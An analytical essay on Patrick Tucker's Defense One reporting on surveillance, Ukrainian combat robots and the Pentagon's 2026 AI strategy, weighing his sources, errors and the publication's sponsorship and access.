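# Patrick Tucker's reporting on military AI and autonomy for Defense One

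## Patrick Tucker, Defense One and The Naked Future

Patrick Tucker is a journalist and the science and technology editor of Defense One, a US publication on defence and national security. He writes mainly about the technology that armed forces buy, test and use, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a frequent subject. He previously spent nine years as deputy editor of The Futurist, a magazine about future trends, according to his biography on Nextgov, Defense One's sister site. By July 2014, when he appeared on The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2014), a Washington radio programme, he was Defense One's technology editor and still editor at large of The Futurist. His only book, *The Naked Future*, had come out that March.

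Defense One is a trade publication for people who work in defence. Its first owner, Atlantic Media, launched it in 2013. Before the launch, Government Executive's *A New Publication for New Challenges in Defense* (2013) listed the intended readers as defence leaders, members of Congress and their staffs, contractors and think-tank analysts. In *Welcome to Defense One*, the first executive editor, Kevin Baron (2013), added "stakeholders and citizens". The commercial value lay in the professional readers. "Sometimes, it's not about the quantity of people you're reaching, but the quality," the publisher, Daniela Fayer, told Digiday for *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*. At that time the site had eight full-time editorial staff and, by its own count, over 600,000 visitors a month.

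Atlantic Media no longer controls Defense One. In March 2020 the private-equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners and the publishing executive Peter Goldstone bought a controlling stake in its parent company (GovExec, *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group*, 2020). The parent now operates as GovExec, and Growth Catalyst Partners was still financing its acquisitions in February 2025 (PrivSource, *GovExec Acquires Federal Business Council*, 2025). GovExec also publishes Government Executive, Nextgov/FCW, Route Fifty and Washington Technology, the last of which it bought in 2021 as part of a group of titles (GovCon Wire, 2021). The sites run one another's stories, and Nextgov reprints many of Tucker's, so a reader who finds the same claim on both sites has found only one report.

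### Four terms that recur in the reporting

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine does a task without a person directing each step. A drone that holds its position in the wind has some autonomy, and one that navigates on its own after losing its radio link has more. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and refers to a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Readers therefore learn little from the word "autonomous" in a headline until they know which function the machine performs alone.

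In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share a task. One operator might direct several drones, choosing where they go and what they look for while the drones fly themselves. If the drones also coordinate with each other, they form a swarm. The more machines one person directs, the less attention they can give each decision.

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are examples. The model learns to predict how a text continues, and further training makes its answers useful. Those answers can be fluent but still inaccurate, which matters when a staff officer uses a model to summarise intelligence.

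An AI agent is software built on such a model that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. It might search a database, read what it finds, write a short program to analyse the results and draft a memo. The model decides each step, so an early mistake can carry through to the end without anyone having checked it.

### The argument of the book

*The Naked Future* is about prediction from personal data. In a passage reproduced by the bookseller K12savings, Tucker writes that "big data" used to be a euphemism for unstructured information locked away in servers or on paper, too bulky to be worth anything. Connected devices changed this through telemetry, which means taking measurements in one place and relaying them to another. A phone transmits its location, a payment card records a purchase, and a sensor in a sewer reports on the water, all in near real time. It is hard to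 avoid being included in such predictions. In the abstract for *The Naked Future*, a 2014 SXSW talk, Tucker gives the example that data scientists can use friends' tweets to predict the location of a person who has never used Twitter.

Tucker's early example of using data to make predictions about individuals is the retail chain Target, which Charles Duhigg described in the *New York Times* in February 2012. Target had records of millions of transactions and a baby registry, in which expectant parents listed what they wanted. The registry let the company's analysts identify a group of customers who were expecting. They could compare that group's shopping with everyone else's, find the purchases that distinguished it, and then look for the same purchases among customers who had told the company nothing. Most prediction of this sort works the same way. A model learns a pattern from people whose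 outcome is already known, and an analyst uses that pattern to predict the outcome for others.

A privacy campaigner could agree with Tucker's argument until its third step, where he says people can use the same technology for their own benefit. "Your data is your best defense against coercive marketing and intrusive government practices," he writes in the introduction, which NetGalley's *The Naked Future* (2014) quotes. He assumes that people now create information in everything they do and that there is no going back, according to the summary of his talk in Carnegie Council's *The Naked Future* (2014). If that is right, people who refuse to look at their own data will still have their behavior predicted, but will miss benefits such as learning what time of day they tend to slip into a bad habit or seeing an illness coming.

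The chapter on education gives an example. Its opening lines, which appear in OpenCourser's *The Naked Future*, put the reader at a girl's parent-teacher conference in 2020, on the eve of a new school year. An ordinary conference reviews a term's marks, but this term has not begun, so anything specific the teacher can tell the parent about the year ahead has to come from earlier records and forecasts. The publisher says prediction can, among other things, estimate how well a pupil will do on a test before taking it. In the first of Tucker's three steps, the girl's past schoolwork leaves a detailed record. A model then compares it with the records of many other pupils and estimates where she will struggle. Finally, her parent and teacher change how she studies before she fails anything.

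She benefits because people who want her to do well see the forecast early enough to act. A selective school's admissions office could use the same forecast to keep her out. A better model would not fix that and might make it worse. The book's optimistic argument therefore depends on rules about who may see a prediction and what they may do with it, which telemetry does not supply.

### What reviewers made of it

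The trade reviewers were friendly. Publishers Weekly's *The Naked Future* (2014) called the book "fascinating and gripping" and passed on its thesis without dispute. (The reviewer also gave each person's annual output of data as 1.8 megabytes, about the size of one phone photograph and surely a slip for something far larger.)

Ronald Bailey reviewed *The Naked Future* for the libertarian magazine Reason in *Welcome to the Naked Future*, which ran under the line "Celebrating the death of privacy". He accepted the book's factual premise, though a libertarian reviewer might have been expected to object, and pointed to Edward Snowden's disclosures of government spying and the gigabytes of data that people hand over voluntarily. The magazine's own notice, *Ronald Bailey Reviews The Naked Future*, presented the book as a more positive take in which individuals might "even regain some measure of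 privacy".

Thong Nguyen of the International Peace Institute reviewed the book in The Global Observatory's *New Book Looks Beyond Big Data Into a Naked Future*. He called Tucker's claim that the world is leaving the age of big data and entering a telemetric one "bold—though not airtight." He doubted that the technologies would reach the "determinism, perfection, and integrated completeness" he found throughout the book, and thought Tucker had traded depth for breadth. He also distinguished false positives, which predict something that will not happen, from false negatives, which miss something that will.

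False positives are the serious problem in predictive policing. Suppose 100 people in a city of 100,000 will commit a violent crime in the coming year, and a model correctly flags 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one percent of everyone else. One percent of the other 99,900 people is 999, so the police get a list of 1,089 names, and about eleven in twelve of those people would not commit a violent crime that year. Violent criminals are so rare that even a model with a low error rate flags mostly the wrong people.

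Nguyen's other objection was political. One of his examples of successful data analysis was the work of Kalev Leetaru, who had used news reports to place Osama bin Laden, in retrospect, within 124 miles of Abbottabad. Nguyen asked what the former rulers of Egypt, Tunisia and Libya would have done with such a method if it had let them predict the Arab Spring, and he answered that governance would still matter greatly. Tucker had seen some of this himself. Nguyen quotes his observation that people get used to surveillance when it makes "submission convenient and resistance incredibly inconvenient", but the two disagree about how much weight to give it.

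### The same machinery in Washington, 2025

Tucker gave the subject much more attention eleven years later. In August 2025 President Trump declared a "crime emergency" in Washington, D.C., took federal control of the city's police and sent in the National Guard. In *How Trump’s DC takeover could supercharge surveillance* (2025), published by Defense One, Tucker argued that the emergency, together with new technology, might expose residents and visitors to unprecedented digital surveillance.

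He began with a precedent, the protests of June 2020, when authorities flew a military-intelligence aircraft and Predator drones over the capital and the FBI sent a Cessna with "dirtboxes", devices that mimic cell towers to collect data from phones. The Secret Service used a related device, the Stingray, in ways that the Department of Homeland Security's own inspector general later found had broken the law. The D.C. government ended a facial-recognition pilot in 2021 after police used it to identify a protester, but Tucker noted that local prohibitions do not bind federalised or military forces.

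The rest follows the book's first two steps closely. Homeland Security already had legal access to public video, social-media posts and records of border crossings. Tucker wrote that predictive policing had been held back by "too much data, fragmented across systems and structures", which is close to his 2014 description of big data before telemetry. That obstacle was shrinking. An executive order in March 2025 had removed barriers to data sharing between agencies, and the government had awarded companies billions of dollars to improve access to its data. One of them, Palantir, disputed a *New York Times* account that described its work as a "master list" of citizens, and Tucker printed the denial.

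The 2025 article does not include the third step, in which people use their own data as a defence. Tucker reported instead that new White House rules no longer required agencies to tell people that an AI system might affect their case, or to let them opt out. Without that notice, people may not know that a prediction exists, and so can hardly use it.

Tucker's evidence is strong on what happened in 2020 and on what the agencies own, since he relied largely on inspectors' findings, agency documents and a Justice Department report that counted seven publicly reported mistaken arrests linked to facial recognition, almost all of Black people. He had less evidence about what would happen next. He quoted Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from a press conference, but nobody from the police, the Guard or Homeland Security on what equipment they meant to use. The last person he cites, Nathan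 Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, had spoken in July, before the takeover. Tucker cites him for the view that the distinction between the United States and China or Russia is shrinking. Wessler is more careful in the words quoted, calling pervasive tracking of video a nightmare that the country has "by and large" avoided, with New Orleans as a worrying exception.

Tucker's article is a forecast, which he hedged with "could" and "perhaps". A former chief of staff at Homeland Security endorsed it in Defiance.News' *Dress rehearsal for a police state?*, arguing that such powers quickly become normal. A few weeks later, Ban the Cams' *D.C. Takeover Shows How Cities Can Lose Control of Surveillance* (2025) reported that federal authorities had gained access to the city's crime centre, a hub linking more than 28,000 cameras. That would be the kind of thing Tucker predicted, but the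 account comes from committed opponents of such cameras, and access to a hub falls short of using AI to track people through it.

### How Defense One gets its stories and its money

Tucker gets much of his access to officials through events. GovExec's agenda for the Defense One Tech Summit on 16 June 2026 listed him as interviewer of the Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology, a NATO major general, the operations chief of the agency that analyses satellite imagery, and the Chief of Naval Research. He has also interviewed a more senior NATO officer, Adm. Pierre Vandier. Defense One runs a series of online events too, called State of Defense. Officials at these events speak on the record, so readers can judge their words for themselves. But the officials give their preferred account of a programme, often with no critic taking part.

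Other stories rely on unnamed sources. One headline in Tucker's archive credits "sources" on how long the Pentagon would need to replace a supplier's AI tools, and another cites "a Pentagon source" on a shake-up of technology offices. This is normal in defence reporting, where officials can lose their jobs for talking to reporters, but it means readers have to rely on Tucker's judgement of who was in a position to know.

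The money comes largely from companies that sell to the government. Between the interviews at the 2026 summit, the agenda listed "Underwriter" slots for SAP, Maximus, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and OpenText. Google's speaker was to explain how defence agencies could use its Gemini model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial AI models. GovExec's president of research shared that session, and Tucker had no part in it. Officials and troops attended free while contractors paid $295, according to GovEvents' *Defense One Tech Summit 2026* (2026).

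Companies also buy articles. When Defense One posted the first episode of Tucker's video series in *Defense One Futures* (Tucker, 2026), the row of news stories at the top of the page included "America can't afford to slow its defense buildup", an item from the arms maker L3Harris labeled "sponsor content". In the headline, L3Harris argues for higher military spending, some of which it would receive. The company lists the piece among its own editorials (L3Harris, 2026). Defense One keeps a page of such articles, several of them from Raytheon and its parent, RTX.

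### The objection from dependence

A critic can fairly say that a publication in this position depends on the people it covers. Officials can decline the next invitation, and sponsors can spend their money with a competitor. In GovExec (2026), an announcement of promotions, the company openly described itself as a "sales and marketing intelligence company", and it gave its editor-in-chief, who oversees Defense One's journalism, a second job as executive vice president for strategy. The likelier harm is to the choice of questions, since no sponsor needs to kill a story if the whole programme is already based on the assumption that the military should adopt AI faster. The summit's agenda appears to be based on that assumption, with sessions on how to scale, integrate and accelerate, and on "why urgency matters in the race to outpace strategic competitors".

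The publication's fullest answer is an interview with Baron, then still executive editor, in GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023). He called editorial freedom a responsibility he took seriously and insisted that the live events "serve one purpose: journalism". The same page ends by inviting companies to buy "brand elevation". Baron also proudly recalled that a retired general had handed President Obama a printed copy of the general's own Defense One op-ed as advice on the Islamic State. The story is good evidence of both the publication's reach and its closeness to its subjects.

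Defense One's *Writers' Guidelines* tell outside contributors how long an op-ed should be and where to put links, but don't mention conflicts of interest. The competing site Breaking Defense (2025) asks everyone who submits an op-ed to disclose relevant financial ties. Defense One's commentators often work in the industry they write about, so its guidelines should include a similar request, which would be easy to add.

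Defense One's published coverage is more reassuring than its rules. In August 2026 it ran *Defense firm L3Harris promotes Mehta to CEO in abrupt leadership change* (Wilkers, 2026), which reported that the company's chief executive had left after a code-of-conduct investigation. The sponsored article followed two months later. This is modest evidence, because no defence publication could have ignored the news and the story came from Washington Technology. Tucker's own work is stronger evidence. The surveillance article contained nothing to please the Pentagon, and in January 2026 he covered the Pentagon's new AI strategy under the headline "Grok is in, ethics are out".

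Defense One's access to the Pentagon faced a harder test in October 2025, when the Pentagon began requiring reporters to sign a document acknowledging new rules in order to hold press passes. CJR's *The Press Leaves the Pentagon* (2025) described the document as a pledge to use only material approved for release. Defense One and seven other trade publications, including Aviation Week, Breaking Defense and Defense News, responded with Defense One's *Defense Trade Press Statement on Media Restrictions at the Pentagon* (2025). It said their journalists "will not sign" a policy that appeared to contravene the First Amendment and threatened to punish reporters for asking legitimate questions. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, defended the rules as best for the troops and for national security in a statement to Axios for *What the new Pentagon media rules actually say* (2025).

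Fox News, the Associated Press and nearly every other major outlet also refused, and dozens of reporters handed in their badges on 15 October, as the AP's David Bauder (2025) reported in *Journalists turn in access badges, exit Pentagon*. Refusing therefore took less courage than it would have taken alone, but Defense One had more to lose than a television network because it covers little besides defence and national security. The CJR piece argued that proximity to power is not the only way to report on government, or even the best, and Tucker's surveillance article, built mostly from public documents, supports the point. Defense One kept some of that proximity. Eight months after the refusal, senior Pentagon officials were scheduled to speak with Tucker at the Tech Summit, in a hotel ballroom that the department does not control and that its suppliers help to pay for.

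## Drones, swarms and ground robots in combat

Two months before that summit, on 15 April 2026, Tucker reported on soldiers who had surrendered to machines, in a story titled "Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't." (Defense One, *Science & Tech*, 2026). It opens with NATO's study of how robots might replace soldiers in assaults. Tucker writes that Ukraine had been using robots this way for more than a year.

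A video from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy about a July 2025 attack had prompted the story the day before. Tucker took the details from what Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade had posted at the time. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a video feed, attacked Russian fortifications together with unmanned ground vehicles carrying explosives. The attack destroyed a dugout. As another ground robot approached, the surviving Russians announced that they were surrendering, and aerial drones escorted them to Ukrainian lines, where they were taken prisoner. The brigade said it had used no infantry and lost nobody. Nothing in its account suggests that a robot chose a target or recognised the surrender by itself.

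These two sources are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, because the brigade was describing its own success and Zelenskyy, speaking nine months later and in far less detail, was promoting his country's robotics industry. Tucker quotes no prisoner and no outside investigator. He credits Olena Kryzhanivska, an editor at the NATO Association of Canada, with first relaying the news in English, but relaying it does not confirm it. Tucker's account also probably contains a mistranslation, since it gives the robots' maker as "Nazemnyi Robotychnyi Kompleks", which is Ukrainian for "ground robotic system".

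Zelenskyy also said that Ukrainian robotics companies, presumably meaning their machines, had carried out more than 22,000 missions at the front in three months, or about 240 a day. Tucker does not say what counts as a mission. Ground robots also haul supplies and evacuate the wounded, and Kryzhanivska, whom he quotes from a February podcast, spoke of only "several documented cases" of strike missions by the start of the year. Most of the 22,000 were therefore probably transport, which spares soldiers a dangerous journey but does not capture trenches. Ukraine has a pressing reason to use machines for both transport and combat. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, a report for the competing Defense News, described an outnumbered army that increasingly relies on machines to hold its front line.

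### Why each machine still needs an operator

An FPV pilot can generally fly only one drone at a time, which Tucker calls the biggest constraint on using them. The drone can give the pilot some relief by flying itself to a set point, loitering there and reconnecting after a brief loss of contact. Ground robots, however, need constant attention, according to John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, whom Tucker cites. Hardie told reporters in February that Ukraine had experimented with autonomous ground navigation but that he didn't think "they're there yet". The robot's operator must also stay in contact with the pilots of the drones overhead, so an assault by robots without infantry can still require a good number of skilled people.

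A drone in open air meets few obstacles, while a ground vehicle has to cope with mud, craters and rubble. Autonomous driving is hard even in peacetime. Steckler's Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), points out that Waymo still needs remote operators to instruct its cars in difficult situations, even though the cars keep to approved roads and carry sensors too bulky for a small robot.

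Jamming makes matters worse because a nearby transmitter can drown out GPS signals, which are weak by the time they reach the ground. According to Hardie, Ukraine has been testing alternatives since 2023, including systems that match camera images to known terrain. The software locates the drone by comparing these images with stored maps, so there is no radio signal for an enemy to jam. Russia's Lancet attack drone uses a method of this kind on its final approach. But stored maps show a place as it was earlier, so the software will still guide the drone there if a tank has left and a bus has taken its place.

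Steckler adds that visual navigation suits high-flying aircraft, which have plenty of satellite imagery to compare against, but that low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent. Many Ukrainian units use a cruder solution, not mentioned in Tucker's story, and connect the drone to its pilot by fibre-optic cable. This link cannot be jammed, and it keeps the human in control.

### What each army wants from autonomy

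Tucker writes that the guidance on Russia's Lancet drone works well enough because the Russians care less than the Ukrainians about whether they hit the intended target or harm bystanders. The Ukrainians want one operator to oversee fleets of air and ground robots, confident that each will hit its assigned target rather than whatever happens to be there when it arrives.

Both judgements are Tucker's own. The only link in the Lancet passage goes to a 2024 Forbes article by David Hambling, whose headline is about Russian automated drones that apparently had not worked as planned, which is hard to square with "well enough". For the Ukrainian side, Tucker quotes Capt. Max Maslii of the 96th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, who describes a "new paradigm" in which drones work out together how to accomplish a mission more efficiently, while people produce them, position them, maintain the systems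 that manage them and turn them on.

Maslii's quoted words support half of the contrast, since he wants machines that cooperate, while Russia sends each Lancet out alone as a flying bomb. But he doesn't mention sparing bystanders, and people who only switch on a fleet would have less chance to check each target than an FPV pilot has now. Ukraine may well be more careful than Russia, and Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities give Tucker's readers good reason to believe it. However, the story offers no evidence about how either army's autonomous weapons choose between targets.

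Tucker cites Eric Brock of Ondas Capital, the investor in the story, to show that venture capitalists are "taking note". Brock says his firm is investing in ground robots for defence and homeland security, but he does not judge whether the robots work.

### From a first surrender to a "won" war

Defense One's claims became stronger over the summer. On 3 June it published "Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning, not just surviving". A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Не просто виживання, а рух до перемоги* (2026), shows that the article was more cautious than its headline. The article distinguished supply and evacuation robots, which people control entirely, from the growing number that AI partly guides. It also reported that Ukrainian officials worried foreign supporters would assume victory too soon.

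Its example of AI guidance was the TFL-1, a module that steers an attack drone to its target after a person has picked it. The manufacturer, The Fourth Law, says this makes a hit four times as likely. The figure is plausible, although it comes from the seller. Steckler cites a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in which AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. He notes that the strikes remain imprecise.

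The war was still going on in July when Tucker's video *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) came out, presented as a look at "how the narrative has shifted". *Chalk One Up for Ukraine* (Nagorski, 2026), published in Time the same month, makes the narrower claim that Ukraine has won in the sense that richer countries now come to it for military help, even though the front lines "scarcely budge". *Ukraine has changed the math of the war* (Bielieskov, 2026) raises the objection in its subtitle, "Why that is not enough to win".

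By October, events had partly supported Tucker's reporting. Axe (2026), in *Silence, Delusion and Robots*, described a decisive Ukrainian victory in the Donbas that had changed expectations of what was possible on the battlefield. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) described Operation Vivaldi, in which ground robots broke into Russian lines, disrupted the defences and cleared the way for infantry. The April story was right that robots could do more than carry supplies, but in Vivaldi they did not replace the infantry.

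Ground autonomy long lagged behind air autonomy but is starting to catch up, according to the introduction to *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines*, a discussion by Hartman, Philips and Panter (2026). Ryan Hartman is from Ondas, which shares its name with Brock's investment firm, so at least one participant had a commercial interest in whether this is true.

Tucker's video series Robot Wars followed in November. Its trailer, *Defense One Futures (2min Trailer)* (Tucker, 2026), introduced the subject as how the United States and NATO are bringing robotics to the front line. The unstated premise is that armies with far more money and far less recent practice than Ukraine's can follow its example.

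### Why the US military may not follow quickly

Steckler, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI and a former Army aviation officer, doubts that they can do so soon. He agrees with Tucker about the machines. He writes that every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which would make little sense if autonomy were about to replace them. Swarms are also immature, and he quotes the chief executive of The Fourth Law, who has an incentive to promote them, calling the state of swarming "overstated". Steckler and Tucker both draw on Kryzhanivska, so their accounts are not fully independent, but Steckler also interviewed soldiers, manufacturers and defence officials.

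The two accounts differ on the obstacles. The line under Tucker's headline names communications and navigation as the obstacles to robotic ground assault. Steckler lists eight barriers: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units and human oversight. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, launched in 2023, ran into several of them. It was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but had delivered hundreds by its deadline. Most were Switchblades, at roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Officials blamed old contracting methods and a selection committee drawn from the armed services.

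Steckler's most telling example comes from his own career. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, an early attempt at human-machine teaming. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could handle, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the pairing until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea, and it was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing its end. A reporter relying on official statements would have described the programme as a success for years.

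Steckler expects even a well-designed robot to face units with no doctrine for using it, too few trained operators and a Pentagon testing office that lost nearly three-quarters of its staff in 2025. This matters to Tucker's readers, some of whom buy equipment, because the April story could leave them believing that robot assaults will arrive once engineers solve navigation. American experiments continue nonetheless. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested four ground vehicles that together detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

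### Two earlier stories

In *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (2014), Tucker reported that the Office of Naval Research would give five universities $7.5 million over five years to study how to build a sense of right and wrong into robots. The Navy's Paul Bello explains in the article that even an unarmed robot may have to decide whom to evacuate first. The ethicist Wendell Wallach distinguishes operational morality, where designers foresee every situation and program a response, from functional morality, where the robot has to do some ethical reasoning itself in situations nobody foresaw. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could behave better than soldiers because they follow the rules of engagement to the letter. Noel Sharkey, also a roboticist, replies that a robot with rules installed "won't really care" and will only follow its designer's idea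 of ethics.

The headline overstated what a research grant could achieve. Tucker also wrote that the US military prohibits fully autonomous lethal robots, but Directive 3000.09 sets conditions on such weapons without banning them. Bello's own position was cautious. In his slides for a talk, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, he wrote that there was no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions to use lethal force. Two years after Tucker's story, Peter Asaro, who was campaigning for a treaty against killer robots, still doubted that a machine could learn such choices from examples and asked who would be responsible if it went wrong, in an article excerpted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2016).

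Twelve years later, engineers are working on a more basic problem than Wallach's functional morality, that of building robots that can reliably identify civilians. Steckler reports that the models usually fitted to drones recognise predefined kinds of equipment and people reasonably well. But telling a combatant from a noncombatant, or a working vehicle from a wreck, takes more sophisticated systems that remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

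Tucker's 2018 Defense One story, *It’s Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm*, has aged worse. It begins by stating that a person with a brain chip "can now pilot a swarm of drones", though the line under the headline does say that the aircraft were simulated. A paralysed volunteer, Nathan Copeland, controlled the three aircraft through an implant that also sent signals back to his brain. Tucker quotes only Justin Sanchez of DARPA, the agency that had paid for the work.

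DARPA spokesman Tim Kilbride gave The Daily Beast a more modest description, quoted in a blog post by WNU Editor (2018). He said Copeland steered one simulated aircraft and kept two others in formation. He also said the trials took place between June 2016 and January 2017, at least nineteen months before a story in which Sanchez placed the experiment a "handful of months ago". According to Warrior Maven, Copeland flew the lead aircraft through hoops on a screen while correcting the sideways drift of the other two. The aircraft were therefore not coordinating with one another the way a swarm would. Tucker's comparison to a "telepathic conversation" referred to an alert that the operator felt as a strong sensation. DARPA later put $104 million into brain interfaces that need no surgery, and the leader of one of its six teams told MIT Technology Review that nothing like them was yet possible.

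### Does admitting problems help to sell the technology?

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, give a reason to be suspicious even of stories that admit problems. They drew on 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023, and found a recurring argument that they name the "one small problem" caveat. The writer of a call praises what a technology has achieved, concedes that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and uses the gap to justify more research money. The writer of one 2021 call, for example, praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, then questioned whether the method would work on practical problems. Widder and colleagues studied grant calls, not journalism, and did not make the comparison with Tucker.

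The April story begins with a historic first and interest from NATO and investors, continues with a section headed "Challenges", and ends with the fleets Maslii hopes for. Tucker also mentions that the Pentagon is seeking the same kind of swarm. An official who wanted a larger budget for robot navigation could use the article, as written, to support the request.

But an honest report on any technology that only partly works would have the same structure, because it has to cover both what works and what doesn't. A grant call also offers money, whereas Tucker recommends no programme and never says that funding would solve the navigation problem. His main source on the technology's limits, Hardie, is an outside analyst whose account is supported by Steckler's later research. Tucker's own stories also suggest that reporting problems is a sign of accuracy, since the 2018 story hardly mentions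 one and is the least reliable of the three. The 2014 story is closer to what Widder and colleagues describe, since it ends with Wallach, from one of the universities sharing the grant, calling for more research. But Tucker also included Sharkey's opinion that the research could not produce a moral robot at all, which a grant call would be unlikely to mention.

The charge of promoting more spending is therefore mostly wrong. A narrower criticism is fair, because the April story discusses only whether robot assault can be made to work. Tucker quotes nobody in Sharkey's role, so nobody responds when Maslii looks forward to a time when operators mainly switch the drones on.

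## The Pentagon's rules for AI and its dispute with Anthropic

Three months before his story on surrendering soldiers, Tucker covered the rules for military AI in Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth issued the strategy on 9 January. The Pentagon announced it the following Monday, the same day Hegseth said that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would offer Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

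The strategy Tucker describes is a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, Hegseth orders seven "pace-setting projects", each with a first demonstration due within six months. Swarm Forge brings elite units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, up to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, Open Arsenal shortens the time it takes to turn intelligence into new weapons, and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. GenAI.mil gives three million staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work. Tucker says there are seven projects but describes only six, leaving out Enterprise Agents.

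Hegseth also gave the department 180 days, which ended on 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tucker saw the importance of this at once. If the law is the only limit, much depends on who interprets it, and he noted that a growing number of lawmakers doubted the administration's ability to understand or follow the law. But he named the wrong official as responsible for the change, which could mislead contractors about which office to contact. The memo gives the job to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, not the one for research and engineering.

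In another slip, which changes the meaning more, Tucker lists "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to eliminate. Hegseth's list of blockers covers data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. He attacks "utopian idealism" in responsible AI later, under a separate heading. Tucker therefore overstates how explicit the hostility to ethics is and misses the hostility to testing, which is how the department finds out whether a system works. He also leaves out the sentence that best supports his headline, in which Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

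Tucker's central observation is correct, since the memo never mentions the department's AI ethics principles. According to WBUR (2026), Heather Roff, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, wrote them in 2019. The Pentagon adopted them in February 2020. Under the principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff can understand and audit how a system was developed, and "governable" means that they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

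### Human judgment or human control

Tucker wrote that under the new clause an AI system only has to meet the legal standard for force in general, not a higher standard of "meaningful human control". He called such control a "long-stated preference" that the strategy had not rescinded, and warned that commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many campaigners for a treaty on such weapons prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". When the Pentagon kept the wording about judgment in the 2023 revision, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that it dated from the directive's first version, in 2012, and had been central to the American position at the United Nations.

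Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any radar it finds in a given area over the next hour. The commander used judgment in studying the area, choosing the weapon and setting the limits, and that may be enough under the directive. Someone who insists on meaningful control would also ask whether a person could see each target before the strike and call it off. The directive can therefore allow a weapon that a standard of meaningful control would forbid, which gives American officials a reason to avoid the campaigners' phrase. Tucker's readers include people who write requirements for weapons, and his wording could lead them to think the policy is stricter than it is.

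His worry about inconsistent interpretation still applies after the correction. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the ambiguities of the old one, and "appropriate" is at least as open to interpretation as "meaningful".

The directive also covers less than Tucker's story implies. It applies only to weapons, so a language model that summarises intelligence falls outside it even if an officer uses the summary to pick a target. The ethics principles do cover such a model, so their absence from the strategy matters most for the chatbots and agents that Hegseth wants everywhere. The principles still applied to weapons in January because, according to the Department of Defense's summary, the directive requires any AI in a weapon system to be consistent with them. However, Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance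 into line with the memo.

### The official reply

A month later, Tucker's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026) reported the Pentagon's answer. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told venture capitalists at an Amazon Web Services event in Florida that the department had signed contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI the previous summer "without a lot of specificity". He said it now wanted all four to accept that it could use any model for every lawful purpose. He also said that the ethics principles still applied, and that people in a hierarchical department follow memos the secretary has approved, "so that's not an issue".

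That argument also applies to Hegseth's January memo, which has the secretary's approval too. In it, he tells staff that "speed wins" and instructs Michael's own office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 are both policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive either. Tucker doesn't mention the board in either story. Asking Michael about it would have tested the assurance better than the general question he answered.

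In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provided evidence on whether people were carrying out the policy. Oliverio (2026) reported for Defense News, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February, the month Michael spoke. In April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI, the same plan that the directive on autonomous weapons tells developers to follow. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had got in the way.

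The auditors did not report that anyone had broken the principles. Hegseth's strategy cannot have started the neglect, because the council stopped meeting before Trump returned to office. But Michael answered as if approving a memo were nearly enough to get it carried out, and with seven in ten posts empty, the department had few people to check whether it was.

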